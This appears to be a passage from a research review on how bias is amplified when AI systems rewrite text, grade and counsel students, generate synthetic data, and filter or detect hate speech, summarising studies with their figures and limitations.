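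The direction of the change also varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B made radiology sentences less certain more often than more certain. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty in tests of a single rewrite. When rewriting scientific findings as news, Claude Haiku 4.5 altered the certainty of 75% of them and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 altered 56%, but GPT-5.4 did no better overall than its smallest version. An instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40% of the rewrites still differed from the original in certainty.

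GPT-5.4 mini judged how certain the texts were. It agreed with the human raters' average better than a typical rater did, although the raters often disagreed. Always choosing the most likely token made the distortion worse, but low temperature protected facts in the translation chains. A developer who lowers the temperature to preserve facts may therefore lose more of the text's caution.

### Stereotypes in repeated summaries

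All the chain results so far concern tone, length, wording, accuracy or certainty. They show that small changes can add up, but they do not measure whether a text becomes more sexist or racist. A hedged claim about women could lose its hedging, as the radiology findings did, but Belem's group did not test such claims.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, measured a social bias. They took a story from an earlier experiment with people, in which a wife cooks for a dinner party where her husband hopes to win a promotion. She also goes out for drinks with friends beforehand, a detail the researchers classed as contrary to gender stereotypes. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten the story, then to shorten its own output two more times in succession. They ran five such chains, all starting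 from the same story.

Averaged over the three steps, ChatGPT kept about 6 percentage points more of the details that fitted gender stereotypes than of those that didn't. Four more experiments, which used other stories and statements, often showed stronger preferences. ChatGPT kept 12 points more of the negative details than of the positive ones, and 32 points more of the social details, such as a student's affair with a professor, than of the non-social ones. It also tended to interpret ambiguous events negatively, for instance by describing a man who takes an old woman's bag as a thief.

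These preferences resemble those of people in the original experiments, except that ChatGPT already favoured details consistent with gender stereotypes in its first summary. People at first retained more of the details that contradicted the stereotypes, and retained more of the stereotypical ones only later in the chain.

This is better evidence of bias in a single summary than of bias that grows. Most of the change happened in the first step, after which the text was nearly stable, and the statistical test averaged over the steps, so it did not measure whether the gap widened. The gender result also rests on one story and one early model. Because the instruction was to shorten, the chains mainly tested which details disappear. They could reveal little about stereotypes that a model adds when it elaborates, the kind of task where Perez and colleagues found the strongest pull.

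### How people learn a model's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tracked a bias as it passed from people to a model and then to other people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants. The main experiment used a task with a known right answer, so they could measure any bias as an error.

Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. They then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. The classifier labeled 65% of new arrays "more sad", although these were also evenly split.

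The classifier enlarged the bias because the human answers were noisy, with only 63% correct. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched towards "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" for every array. If the pictures give no clue to the label, a classifier matches the most labels by always choosing the more common answer, as in Taori and Hashimoto's example of the nurses and doctors.

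Next, 50 new participants judged 150 arrays alone and showed no overall bias. For each of 300 more arrays, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the classifier disagreed. Their first answers matter more, because participants gave them before seeing the classifier's response to that array and so could not have copied it. The share of "more sad" among these first answers rose from 51% in the first block of 50 arrays to 61% in the last.

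For the human-only control, another 50 people saw answers from the first group and then judged new arrays. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. Another 50 then saw these people's answers in place of the classifier's. Glickman and Sharot also ran two versions with false labels, with 50 participants each.

| Whose answers participants saw | What the researchers told them | "More sad" in the answers shown | "More sad" in participants' own first answers |
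|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's | They came from AI | 65% | 50.7% in the first block, 61.4% in the last |
| The classifier's | They came from a person | 65% | 50.5% in the first block, 55.3% in the last |
| People's | They came from AI | 55% | 49.0% in the first block, 54.6% in the last |
| People's | They came from a person | 55% | 51.5% on average, with no significant rise |

Both the answers and their label affected participants' bias. The classifier's answers had more influence when participants believed they came from AI, and people's answers produced a lasting bias only when they were labelled as AI output. The answers in the human-only control were less biased to begin with, which partly explains the difference between the first and last rows.

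Participants did not end up more biased than the answers they had seen in any of the four versions. The classifier amplified the bias, and participants moved part or all of the way towards the classifier's level. The experiment did not complete a second round, because nobody trained a new classifier on the final group's answers. Such a classifier might be even more biased, but the experiment did not test this.

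A second task shows that people can learn accuracy from a program in the same way as bias. Glickman and Sharot asked 120 participants what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going right. One program, which participants believed to be a trained AI, overestimated the figure by 25 percentage points on average. After 30 trials with it, participants' own average overestimate had risen from 0.6 to 2.7 points, an increase equal to about 8% of the program's bias. With a program that was always right, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equally large by the paper's measures.

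Both results appeared again when the researchers gave new groups of 50 people a single program for five blocks. The average lean with the biased program was about 5 points and grew from block to block. The improvement with the accurate program also grew over time.

### Generated pictures of financial managers

The experiments with faces and dots tested perception. To study judgements about social groups, Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 portraits of financial managers, 85 of which showed white men. According to the labour statistics they cite, men of all races hold about 44% of these jobs in the United States.

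The experiment had 100 participants, half of them in a control group. In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six real people, balanced for age and attractiveness, with a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black). They chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. The other half then saw three of the generated portraits at a time, for 1.5 seconds, in 100 trials, while the control group saw abstract fractal patterns. Both groups then repeated the first task.

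After seeing the portraits, participants chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In the control group, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. These changes differ by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 13 points, so the evidence that there is an effect is much stronger than the estimate of its size. Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a slightly modified version of the experiment, though a replication by another team would be stronger support.

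The comparison with fractals rules out that people simply drift towards white men when they repeat the task. But some participants may have guessed the purpose of the study, since they had just seen hundreds of pictures labelled as financial managers and then had to pick out a financial manager. A control group that saw the same number of portraits, but with a balanced demographic mix, would show how much of the effect came from learning the pictures' mix of people and how much from seeing portraits of managers at all.

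### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that it is unknown how long such effects last. They tested people during or immediately after intensive exposure to one source. Someone who uses AI at work sees fewer examples of any one occupation in an hour, but may see them for years, along with real colleagues who do not fit the pattern. Participants also had to judge by face alone, whereas a recruiter has a work history to read. The work history might weaken the influence of the pictures, or the pictures might affect how the recruiter reads it.

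The rewriting chains are artificial in a different way, because they repeat the same kind of instruction up to 100 times and no person corrects the text. Most ordinary text is probably rewritten far fewer times, so the first step is the most relevant. In the summaries and the scientific paraphrases, most of the change happened in that step. Long unsupervised chains are more likely where software agents pass messages to one another, but such agents usually have different instructions and access to other information.

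Fresh information can interrupt either kind of loop. An editor who returns to the original article can restore the lorry driver, and a person who learns the right answers can discover that a program is biased. Participants in the faces and dots experiments received no such correction while they worked with the biased systems, so the experiments measure how readily people absorb a bias when nothing contradicts it. In a workplace, the effect also depends on how often people receive corrections.

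## Evidence from education

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) cites a US survey in which one in four teachers had used generative AI to assess student work. Developers need student work to build and test AI assessment tools, but privacy and copyright rules make real submissions hard to share, so some researchers generate imitations with a model. This makes a loop possible. Developers build or test a feedback tool on imitated essays and programs, the tool's feedback shapes what later students write, and a model may then imitate that later work.

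### Imitating student work

SCALEFeedback, a public dataset of synthetic university coursework, covers the first steps of this loop. In *Open Synthetic University Assignment Rubric and Submission Dataset*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 10,000 of 45,126 real submissions from 59 computing courses at Monash University in Australia and had a model write an imitation of each.

Before any model generated text, Qian and colleagues excluded every case in which the assignment, marking guide and submission together exceeded 7,500 words. This removed large projects and, within an assignment, the students who wrote the most. If some groups tend to write longer submissions than others, the filter changed the mix of students in the data.

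OpenAI's o3-pro then moved each assignment to a new setting, so that a warehouse database became a bus scheduling system. A second model, o4-mini, read a real submission, listed its errors, estimated its mark and wrote an imitation with similar errors. It then marked the imitation and revised it until that mark was close to the one it had estimated for the real submission. In the paper's example, a student who scored 65 out of 100 joined two database tables in a way that dropped customers without orders, and the imitation dropped bus routes without maintenance records.

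This step assumes that o4-mini can identify what is characteristic of a student's work. Habits that it misses or treats as unimportant may be absent from the imitation. Its marking also determines when an imitation is good enough, so bias in the marking can enter the text. For example, if o4-mini undervalued the prose of second-language writers, it would produce weaker imitations of their work.

To check the result, three models marked about 200 real submissions and their imitations. The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.62 and differed by 20 marks on average. The largest differences were among the weakest students. The 41 real submissions with fewer than 40 marks averaged 18, but their imitations averaged 48. Part of this rise is a statistical effect, because a group selected for low marks includes some submissions that the markers underrated by chance. But the same effect should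 have made imitations of the best work score lower than the originals, and their average marks were almost the same. Qian and colleagues suggest a more likely explanation, that the models tend to write coherent, working answers and struggle to imitate severe confusion.

A group difference could disappear in this way even if the model had no information about the students. Suppose 30% of the students in one group fail and 10% in another, and the imitations raise each failing mark by 30. The first group's average rises by 9 marks and the second's by 3, which narrows the gap between them by 6. Testing a tool on the imitations would then cover very little of the work that the first group most needs help with.

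Qian and colleagues did not measure whether this happened. They give no results by gender, first language or any other student attribute, and the published table has no columns for these. The privacy filter removed every name and student number in the sample they tested, which protects the students but also prevents later users of the dataset from checking for group differences. They warn against using the dataset to identify struggling students, and advise against using it as the only training data for an AI tutor because doing so could accelerate model collapse.

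### Building and testing tools on the imitations

Ten commercial models then gave feedback on 100 real submissions and their imitations. An automated scorer checked each piece of feedback for seven features, such as a summary of the student's performance or some encouragement. The assumption is that an imitation is a good substitute if it receives the same kind of feedback as the original. On average, the feedback on the two versions matched on 85% of the features.

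Three of the seven features inflate that figure. They were present in almost all the feedback or absent from almost all of it, so agreement on them was at least 98% whatever the submission said. On the other four, agreement averaged 74%. When the feedback on a real submission included encouragement, the feedback on its imitation did so only 57% of the time. Some of this mismatch may be randomness, since a model can respond differently to the same text twice. But audits of AI feedback have found that encouragement also varies with the student's background, so a test on imitations could easily miss a bias in encouragement.

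Models wrote the imitations, gave the feedback and scored that feedback. Qian and colleagues call this a potential "hall of mirrors", in which models give higher scores to text that resembles their own.

The same research group has since used synthetic submissions to build DeanLLM, a tool to screen AI feedback before students see it (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Experts rated AI feedback on these submissions, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the ratings. The model agreed with the experts 79.8% of the time. DeanLLM can also have poor feedback rewritten or choose the best of several versions.

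The experts provided the human judgement that the SCALEFeedback test lacked, but they were judging feedback on synthetic student work. If that work contains little severe confusion, DeanLLM has few examples of good feedback on such confusion. The 79.8% is an overall figure, so it could hide lower accuracy on feedback to a particular group of students.

### Simulated students and synthetic records

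SCALEFeedback imitates one finished piece of work at a time. Other researchers have a model play a student who answers questions or talks to a tutor. This approach could in principle also show how students respond to feedback.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that simulating students with these models runs into a "competence paradox". A model that can do algebra keeps that ability when it simulates a student who can't, so its mistakes tend to be superficial slips. Real students often have stable misconceptions. For example, a child who believes that longer decimals are always larger will consistently say that 0.125 is more than 0.5, whereas a model simulating that child may get the next question right. Yuan and colleagues also warn that a simulation can reduce the variety of real learners to stereotypes. They ask developers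 to state what a simulated student knows, what causes its errors and whether it learns.

Comparisons with real students support the general concern. *StudentSim* (2026) cites evidence that simulated students differ from real ones in how many problems they solve and in the errors they make. Teachers found them too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that telling a model to answer as a student in a certain grade changes its answers but does not reliably make them match those of real students in that grade. Some systems do better, including one listed in *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) whose output had a correlation of 0.72 with real student data, which corresponds to about half of the variation.

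An overall correlation does not show whether a simulation works equally well for every group. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) notes that researchers rarely even check whether simulated students have the same spread of ability as real ones. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) created simulated classes using 48 first names from four racial or ethnic groups. The results varied by name, which the paper treats as a possible sign of stereotyping.

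Simulated learners may also be poor judges of feedback. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) found that models overrated feedback with a lot of detail and many symbols. A developer who relied on these ratings could end up with a tutor that writes more than students want to read. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues compared five models' simulated answers to a questionnaire about study habits and found that their validity was mixed.

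Synthetic student records, which are tables of marks and personal details, raise the problem of subgroups more directly. *Synthetic Data in Education* (Chinodakufa, Shafin and Ahmed, 2026) compares six ways of generating them from a table of 10,000 students. Three methods resampled or blended existing records. A model trained on their output predicted real records almost as well as one trained on real data, but the synthetic records were so close to the real ones that they gave almost no privacy. The other three methods, all neural networks, protected privacy much better but lost accuracy, and the best of them kept 83% of the predictive performance.

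These scores describe the whole table, and the smallest racial or ethnic group made up only 7% of it. One of the measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a real and a synthetic column. If a generator reproduced every other group perfectly but got this group's maths marks completely wrong, the distance for the maths column would be at most 0.07. Five of the six methods had average distances of 0.10 or more, so such an error would be very hard to notice.

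One of the methods, SMOTE, can add records for small groups by creating synthetic students whose values fall between those of two similar real ones. This corrects a group's size in the data, but it cannot create students outside the range of those already there. Good predictions also don't guarantee fairness. Chinodakufa and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers deliberately made synthetic educational datasets 156% less fair on average while preserving the performance of models trained on them.

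### Feedback and grades for different students

The best evidence of group differences comes from the next step, where a tool responds to a student. Researchers can give a model the same essay several times, changing only the description of its author, and compare the results.

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, and varied how the prompt described the student. When the prompt described the student as an English language learner, the models wrote more about spelling, verbs and tenses and less about evidence and argument. When it described the student as Black, they used words such as "powerful" and "experience" more often and "unclear" and "evidence" less often. Students described as female received more affectionate comments, while those described as male received more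 comments about evidence and reasoning.

To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues counted how often the 20 most distinctive words for each label appeared. The words for English learners rose from 4.9% of the feedback to 8.7%. The words for Black students rose from 1.0% to 2.9% when the label was "Black" and to 1.4% when it was "White". Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had chosen these words for being more common in the same feedback, so the size of the increase and the consistent themes across models are more informative than the fact that the words became more common.

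Some adaptation may help, since an English learner may well want more advice on grammar. Giving less advice on the argument when the essay is identical is harder to defend. The effect also depends heavily on the information the tool receives. The shifts were smaller and less consistent when it received only a first name.

Even with names removed, however, a student's writing can reveal their demographic group. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that a model's scoring errors for non-native English writers increased when it correctly identified them as non-native, although the pattern varied between sets of essays.

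*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest of these tests of grading. Gayed used a version of Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 480 human-scored essays, to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Trained raters had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within the same band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of four European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On the five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays.

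These gaps affected the final results. Of the essays that the raters placed in the low band, the model moved 52% of those by speakers of European languages to a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. It agreed with the raters on 86% of the high-band essays by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

The cause is uncertain because the bands are broad and the raters' exact scores are not public. German speakers did better on the test overall, so their essays may also have been better within each band. A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the gap. If scores in each regional group followed a bell curve fitted to the group's share of essays in the three bands, the European-language essays would be about 0.1 points ahead in the medium band and almost level in the low one. Random errors by the raters could account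 for some of the rest, since a low rating is more likely to be a mistake if the writer comes from a stronger group. The fine-tuning data do not explain the gap, because they contained similar numbers of essays by Korean and Spanish speakers, but the model scored the Korean speakers lower than average for their band and the Spanish speakers higher.

Explanations also vary with the student's profile. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain science and mathematics problems to invented Indian and American students. The explanations for the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles differed by up to 2.55 school grades on readability formulas. These formulas mostly measure word and sentence length, so a lower grade could mean a clearer explanation. But the models also chose easier material for some profiles without any evidence of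 the students' ability.

Evidence on lesson and behaviour plans is thinner. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families and schools. The testers gave tools from MagicSchool and Google the same description of a struggling, aggressive student 50 times with names typical of white students and 50 times with names typical of Black students. Education Week (2025) reported that "Annie" tended to get strategies for calming the situation, while "Lakeesha" tended to get immediate responses. According to Privacy International's summary, some lesson plans also relied on stereotypes, but the companies could not reproduce the findings.

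Evaristo (2026), in *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations leads to…*, describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 American teachers' comments on mathematics work also showed small differences by race and gender. None of these audits compares a model with teachers on the same work, so they can't show whether replacing a teacher's feedback with a model's would reduce or increase bias.

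### Counselling and the value of detail

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) tested how a student's background changes the advice models give on courses, colleges and careers. They wrote 900 short case descriptions, covering ten kinds of decision at nine levels of information. At the lowest level, they told the model only that a student was under consideration. At higher levels, they added teachers' impressions or figures such as grades and attendance. They used each description 15 times, once with each of 14 labels for race and gender, income or family background, and once with just "a student". Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, answered three multiple-choice questions about each version, which produced 243,000 responses.

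The table shows how much some labels changed the average rating, compared with "a student", when the models had almost no other information. Ratings ran from 1 to 4, and higher ratings were more favourable.

| Label | Decision | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | Plans after graduation | −0.59 |
| Affluent | Plans after graduation | +0.39 |
| Low-income | College advice | −0.42 |
| Affluent | College advice | +0.47 |
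| African American female | College advice | +0.37 |
| Asian female | College advice | +0.36 |
| Immigrant family | Selection for gifted programmes | −0.34 |

Income had the most consistent effect. In planning for life after graduation, ratings for low-income and affluent students differed by almost a full point. Race had mixed effects. Asian students usually received higher ratings, as they often do from teachers. African American women also received higher ratings in college advice, where research on teachers has found the opposite. Hispanic men received lower ratings for extracurricular activities and gifted programmes. Overall, 111 of 756 combinations of label, decision and level of information showed a statistically reliable difference.

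These differences were much smaller when the information was more detailed. The average change, ignoring its direction, was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete measures. For labels about income and class, it fell from 0.31 with almost no information to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps in the information with associations about the group.

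The study measures bias relative to the rating for "a student" with no label, so the 0.19 does not simply reflect gaps between groups. When a vague description was negative, nearly every label raised the rating. In selection for gifted programmes, the increase was 0.52 for Asian women and 0.56 for African American men. Both count as large biases, although the two groups were treated almost alike.

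More detail did not always reduce the bias either. When asked whether a student's problems came from a lack of effort, the models judged immigrant students 0.25 points more harshly than the unlabelled student if the descriptions were positive but vague, and 0.30 points more sympathetically if the descriptions included average grades and attendance. With this added detail, DeepSeek Reasoner also still had a favourable bias of 0.29 points, while GPT-5.2 showed little bias at any level of detail.

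Concrete measures such as grades can also be biased. If an essay scorer like Gayed's helped determine students' grades, a counselling model could pass on the scorer's bias even if it treated students with the same grades identically. The audit could not detect this because the researchers made up the grades and used the same ones for every label.

### How much of the loop has evidence

None of these studies follows a group difference through a full loop. The evidence for each link is as follows.

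| Link | What researchers measured | Results by student group |
|---|---|---|
| Student work to imitation | Marks, length and style in SCALEFeedback | None |
| Imitation to tool | DeanLLM's agreement with experts | None in the overall accuracy figure |
| Tool to feedback, grades or advice | Differences when the student's label or first language changes | Several audits, with clear differences |
| Feedback to later student work | Average learning outcomes | None |

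For the last link, Qian, Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that students can learn about as much from AI feedback as from human feedback in some settings. This average result does not show whether English learners who get more advice on grammar later write weaker arguments. The experiments with faces and portraits make it plausible that students would absorb a bias from a tool, but they did not involve feedback on schoolwork.

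Multiplying the separate effects would not give a reliable estimate for the whole loop, because they come from different models and tasks and may work in opposite directions. For example, SCALEFeedback's synthetic student work could shrink a gap in marks that a biased grader later widens. The audited tools were also not trained on SCALEFeedback, so their biases do not show how synthetic student work affects a tool.

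Unlike a closed loop, a school takes in new students every year. Their work is the fresh human data that in theory limits amplification, provided they write it without much help from AI. A university that holds both the submissions and its students' records could test this directly by measuring the same group differences in the original work, the imitations, the feedback and the next year's submissions. It could do this without publishing any student's data.

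## Evidence from content moderation

Social media companies use automated detectors to find hate speech, and AI developers use similar filters to clean the text they train models on. Together, these uses can form a loop that reinforces bias. Suppose a detector too often flags harmless posts in one dialect. If a developer removes the flagged text, the next language model is trained on less of the dialect and may perform worse on it. If that model then labels posts or generates examples to train the next detector, the new detector may make even more mistakes on the dialect, and the users it wrongly flags may leave. Most of the evidence concerns single steps in this loop, and it is strongest for flagging and filtering.

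### How detectors learn to over-flag a dialect

Much of this research is about African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans use. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets labelled by paid online workers. In the smaller collection, of about 25,000 tweets, the workers had labelled each tweet "hate speech", "offensive" or neither. Tweets that a word-based dialect classifier rated as more likely to be in African American English were more often labelled offensive, with a correlation of 0.42.

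A detector trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because it was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%). The workers had labelled more than three-quarters of the collection offensive, so a detector could score well by flagging many tweets. The true false-alarm rate may be even higher than 46.3%, because a harmless tweet that the workers mistakenly labelled offensive counts as a correct detection when the detector flags it.

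In theory, fresh human labels limit how far a bias can grow beyond the human level, but here the human labels were biased too. Sap and colleagues (2019) asked new workers to rate 1,351 tweets to test whether more context would reduce the bias. Without extra information, 42.5% of the ratings of tweets in African American English said that the tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found systematic racial bias in all five Twitter datasets they examined in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019).

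Some of this bias may come from swear words rather than grammar. Perspective, a public toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave the harmless sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) examined a dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with standard English versions written by online workers. They found that the original tweet contained more swear words in over 10% of the pairs. A model that reacts differently to the two versions may therefore be reacting to the swearing. The false alarms affect the people who wrote the posts either way, but the cause affects which remedy is likely to work.

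General-purpose language models can now classify posts without special training. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 3,000 English sentences, 2,400 of them harmless, and on versions of the same sentences in five dialects. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer for 20% to 23% of the sentences, depending on the dialect, and the newer GPT-4 Turbo for 8% to 11%. Harmless sentences were more likely to be relabelled as hateful in African American or Jamaican dialect than in British, Indian or Singaporean dialect.

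Part of this instability has little to do with minority dialects. GPT-4 Turbo changed its answer more often for British dialect (10.5%) than for African American dialect (8.5%). The paper is also inconsistent about whether harmless or hateful sentences changed label more often. Another language model wrote the dialect versions, so the test may partly measure reactions to a model's imitation of a dialect. However, native speakers among the researchers found a sample of the sentences reasonable.

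### Filtering before training

The best-known study of filtering, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined C4, a collection of 365 million web pages that developers have used to train several language models. It compared versions of C4 with and without a filter that discards any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The filter removed 42% of the pages that a classifier identified as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

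Much of the discarded text was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, some of which were about subjects such as same-sex marriage, were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity.

A fixed word list cannot become more biased from round to round, as a trained detector might, because it does not learn. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to the feedback loop because it covers 16 automated filters, including ones for toxicity and quality. Most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American English, especially when the text came from social media or song lyrics. The paper also covers 12 training collections. In one general-purpose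 collection, only 0.007% of the documents appeared to be in African American English.

These counts depend on a classifier that is often wrong. Three native speakers of African American English read 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier gave a 50% to 60% probability of being in African American English, but in only 23% of those it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier, so their 42% figure is partly based on pages that were not in African American English.

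African American English was scarce in C4 even before the word list was applied, so the list is not the main cause. Deas and colleagues found that the dialect made up 0.11% of documents without the list and 0.07% with it. The list also changed which features of the dialect remained. Sentences that leave out "is" or "are", such as "he running", were the most frequently detected feature before filtering but much less prominent after it. Training on the filtered text would therefore expose a model to less of the dialect and a different mix of its features.

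Filtering alone does not make the loss compound, because developers usually start each new collection from the web, not from the previous filtered collection. If a filter removes 42% of the dialect every time, about 58% is left every time. The dialect's share of each new collection keeps falling only if the filter becomes stricter with the dialect or the web contains less of it. A trained filter could become stricter if the models that supply its labels or examples become worse at processing the dialect.

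### What the next model understands

Dodge and colleagues wrote that models trained on such text will perform poorly for people with minority identities, but they did not train models to test this. Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, Amazon's widely used shopping chatbot, by asking it questions in several English dialects. They found that it gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritised dialects, and that typing errors made the difference larger.

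They suggest that filtering can limit a model's understanding of these dialects. However, they could only send questions to Rufus, so they could not separate the effect of filtering from the general scarcity of dialect text, later tuning or the software that Amazon built around the model. Answering shopping questions also differs from judging whether a post is hateful. A more direct test would train the same model on C4 with and without the word-list filter and compare how well each version classifies posts in the dialect. Dodge's group has published both versions of the data.

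### Model-written examples and identity terms

Models can also write training examples for detectors. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people at changing a post as little as possible so that its correct label flipped, for instance from hateful to harmless. Pairing each original post with its edited version should teach a detector which words matter. Hate speech detectors trained on people's edits worked best on posts from new sources, closely followed by those trained on ChatGPT's edits.

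Many of the models' edits had the wrong label. The researchers had assumed that every edit flipped the label, and then checked a sample of 100 from each system. For hate speech, 42% of ChatGPT's sampled edits had not flipped it, compared with 14% for sexism. A detector trained on these edits learns from harmless posts marked as hateful, or hateful ones marked as harmless.

Sen and colleagues also warn that a detector may learn to treat identity terms, such as the name of a religious or ethnic group, as signs of hate. Adding such a term is a common way to turn a harmless post into a hateful one, and in their regression, these edits were easier for a detector to learn from. The regression measured ease of learning, not false alarms, so it does not show that detectors make this mistake. It also included people's edits, so the problem is not unique to text from models.

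Adding generated posts to a detector's training data could cause false alarms. Suppose a detector learns from 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts, and the name of a religious group appears in 100 of the hateful ones and 50 of the harmless ones. A simple detector that multiplies the evidence from separate words will double the odds of hate when a post contains the name. A model then writes 1,000 more hateful posts, 400 of which contain the name, and 1,000 more harmless ones, 50 of which contain it. The name now appears in 25% of all hateful posts and 5% of all harmless ones, so a detector trained on all of them will multiply the odds by five, even when the post is harmless.

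Suppose a harmless complaint about a noisy neighbour mentions that the neighbour belongs to the group, and its other words suggest a 20% chance of hate, or odds of 1 to 4. The first detector calculates odds of 2 to 4, or a 33% chance, and the second calculates odds of 5 to 4, or a 56% chance. If the threshold is 50%, only the second detector flags the post.

The error can also reinforce itself. If the second detector relabels the training data and marks 30 of the 100 harmless posts with the name as hateful, the name will multiply the odds of a hateful label by about 7.3 for the third detector, even though what people write has not changed.

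The same method can weaken the association if the examples are balanced. If the model had included the name in 400 of its harmless posts as well as 400 of its hateful ones, the name would appear in 25% of all hateful posts and 22.5% of all harmless ones. The name's presence would then multiply the odds that a post is hateful by only 1.1, less than in the original human data.

### Synthetic examples for neglected groups

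*A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024) tested whether synthetic posts could help detectors find hate against groups that rarely appear in training data. The researchers started with 1,000 human-labelled posts and added up to 30,000 synthetic ones. Some came from language models, and others from simple word edits, such as swapping two words or replacing one with a synonym. For comparison, they also trained a detector on repeated copies of the original 1,000 posts.

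The table gives the F1 score for hateful posts, by the kind of group concerned. The last two columns show the best overall set-up of each type.

| Group category | Original posts only | Original posts repeated | Word edits | Model-written posts | Model-written posts and word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.666 | 0.695 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.756 | 0.778 |
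| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.559 | 0.596 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.793 | 0.815 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.573 | 0.628 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.588 |

Adding model-written posts improved detection for every category, but word edits worked better for every category except age and used a fraction of the computing power. A mixture of the two usually worked best. For religion and origin, repeating the original posts worked about as well as adding model-written ones.

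Annotators judged none of the model-written posts they checked from the best set-up to be realistic. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from longer training and more varied wording, not from new information about how people write about these groups. The gains are still useful, but they are weak evidence that a model can supply the speech a dataset lacks.

Casula and Tonelli used a detector trained on the same 1,000 posts to decide which model-written posts to keep. If that detector was biased, the posts they kept could have reflected its bias. They also note that model-written examples can make a detector rely more on identity terms. To counter this, they generated both harmless and hateful posts about each group.

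Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a much larger scale in *PersonaHate*. Eight language models wrote 791,283 short texts about 34 identity groups in the voices of invented speakers. Six automated judges voted on whether each text was hateful. The final training set contained 67,452 texts, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples for each group. As in the balanced example above, the equal numbers should prevent a group's name from becoming a sign of hate.

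The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on this set and tested it on 12 groups for which it had performed badly. These are some of its F1 scores.

| Group | Before training | After training on about 2,000 texts on that group | After training on all 34 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 25.5% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Muslims | 37.9% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
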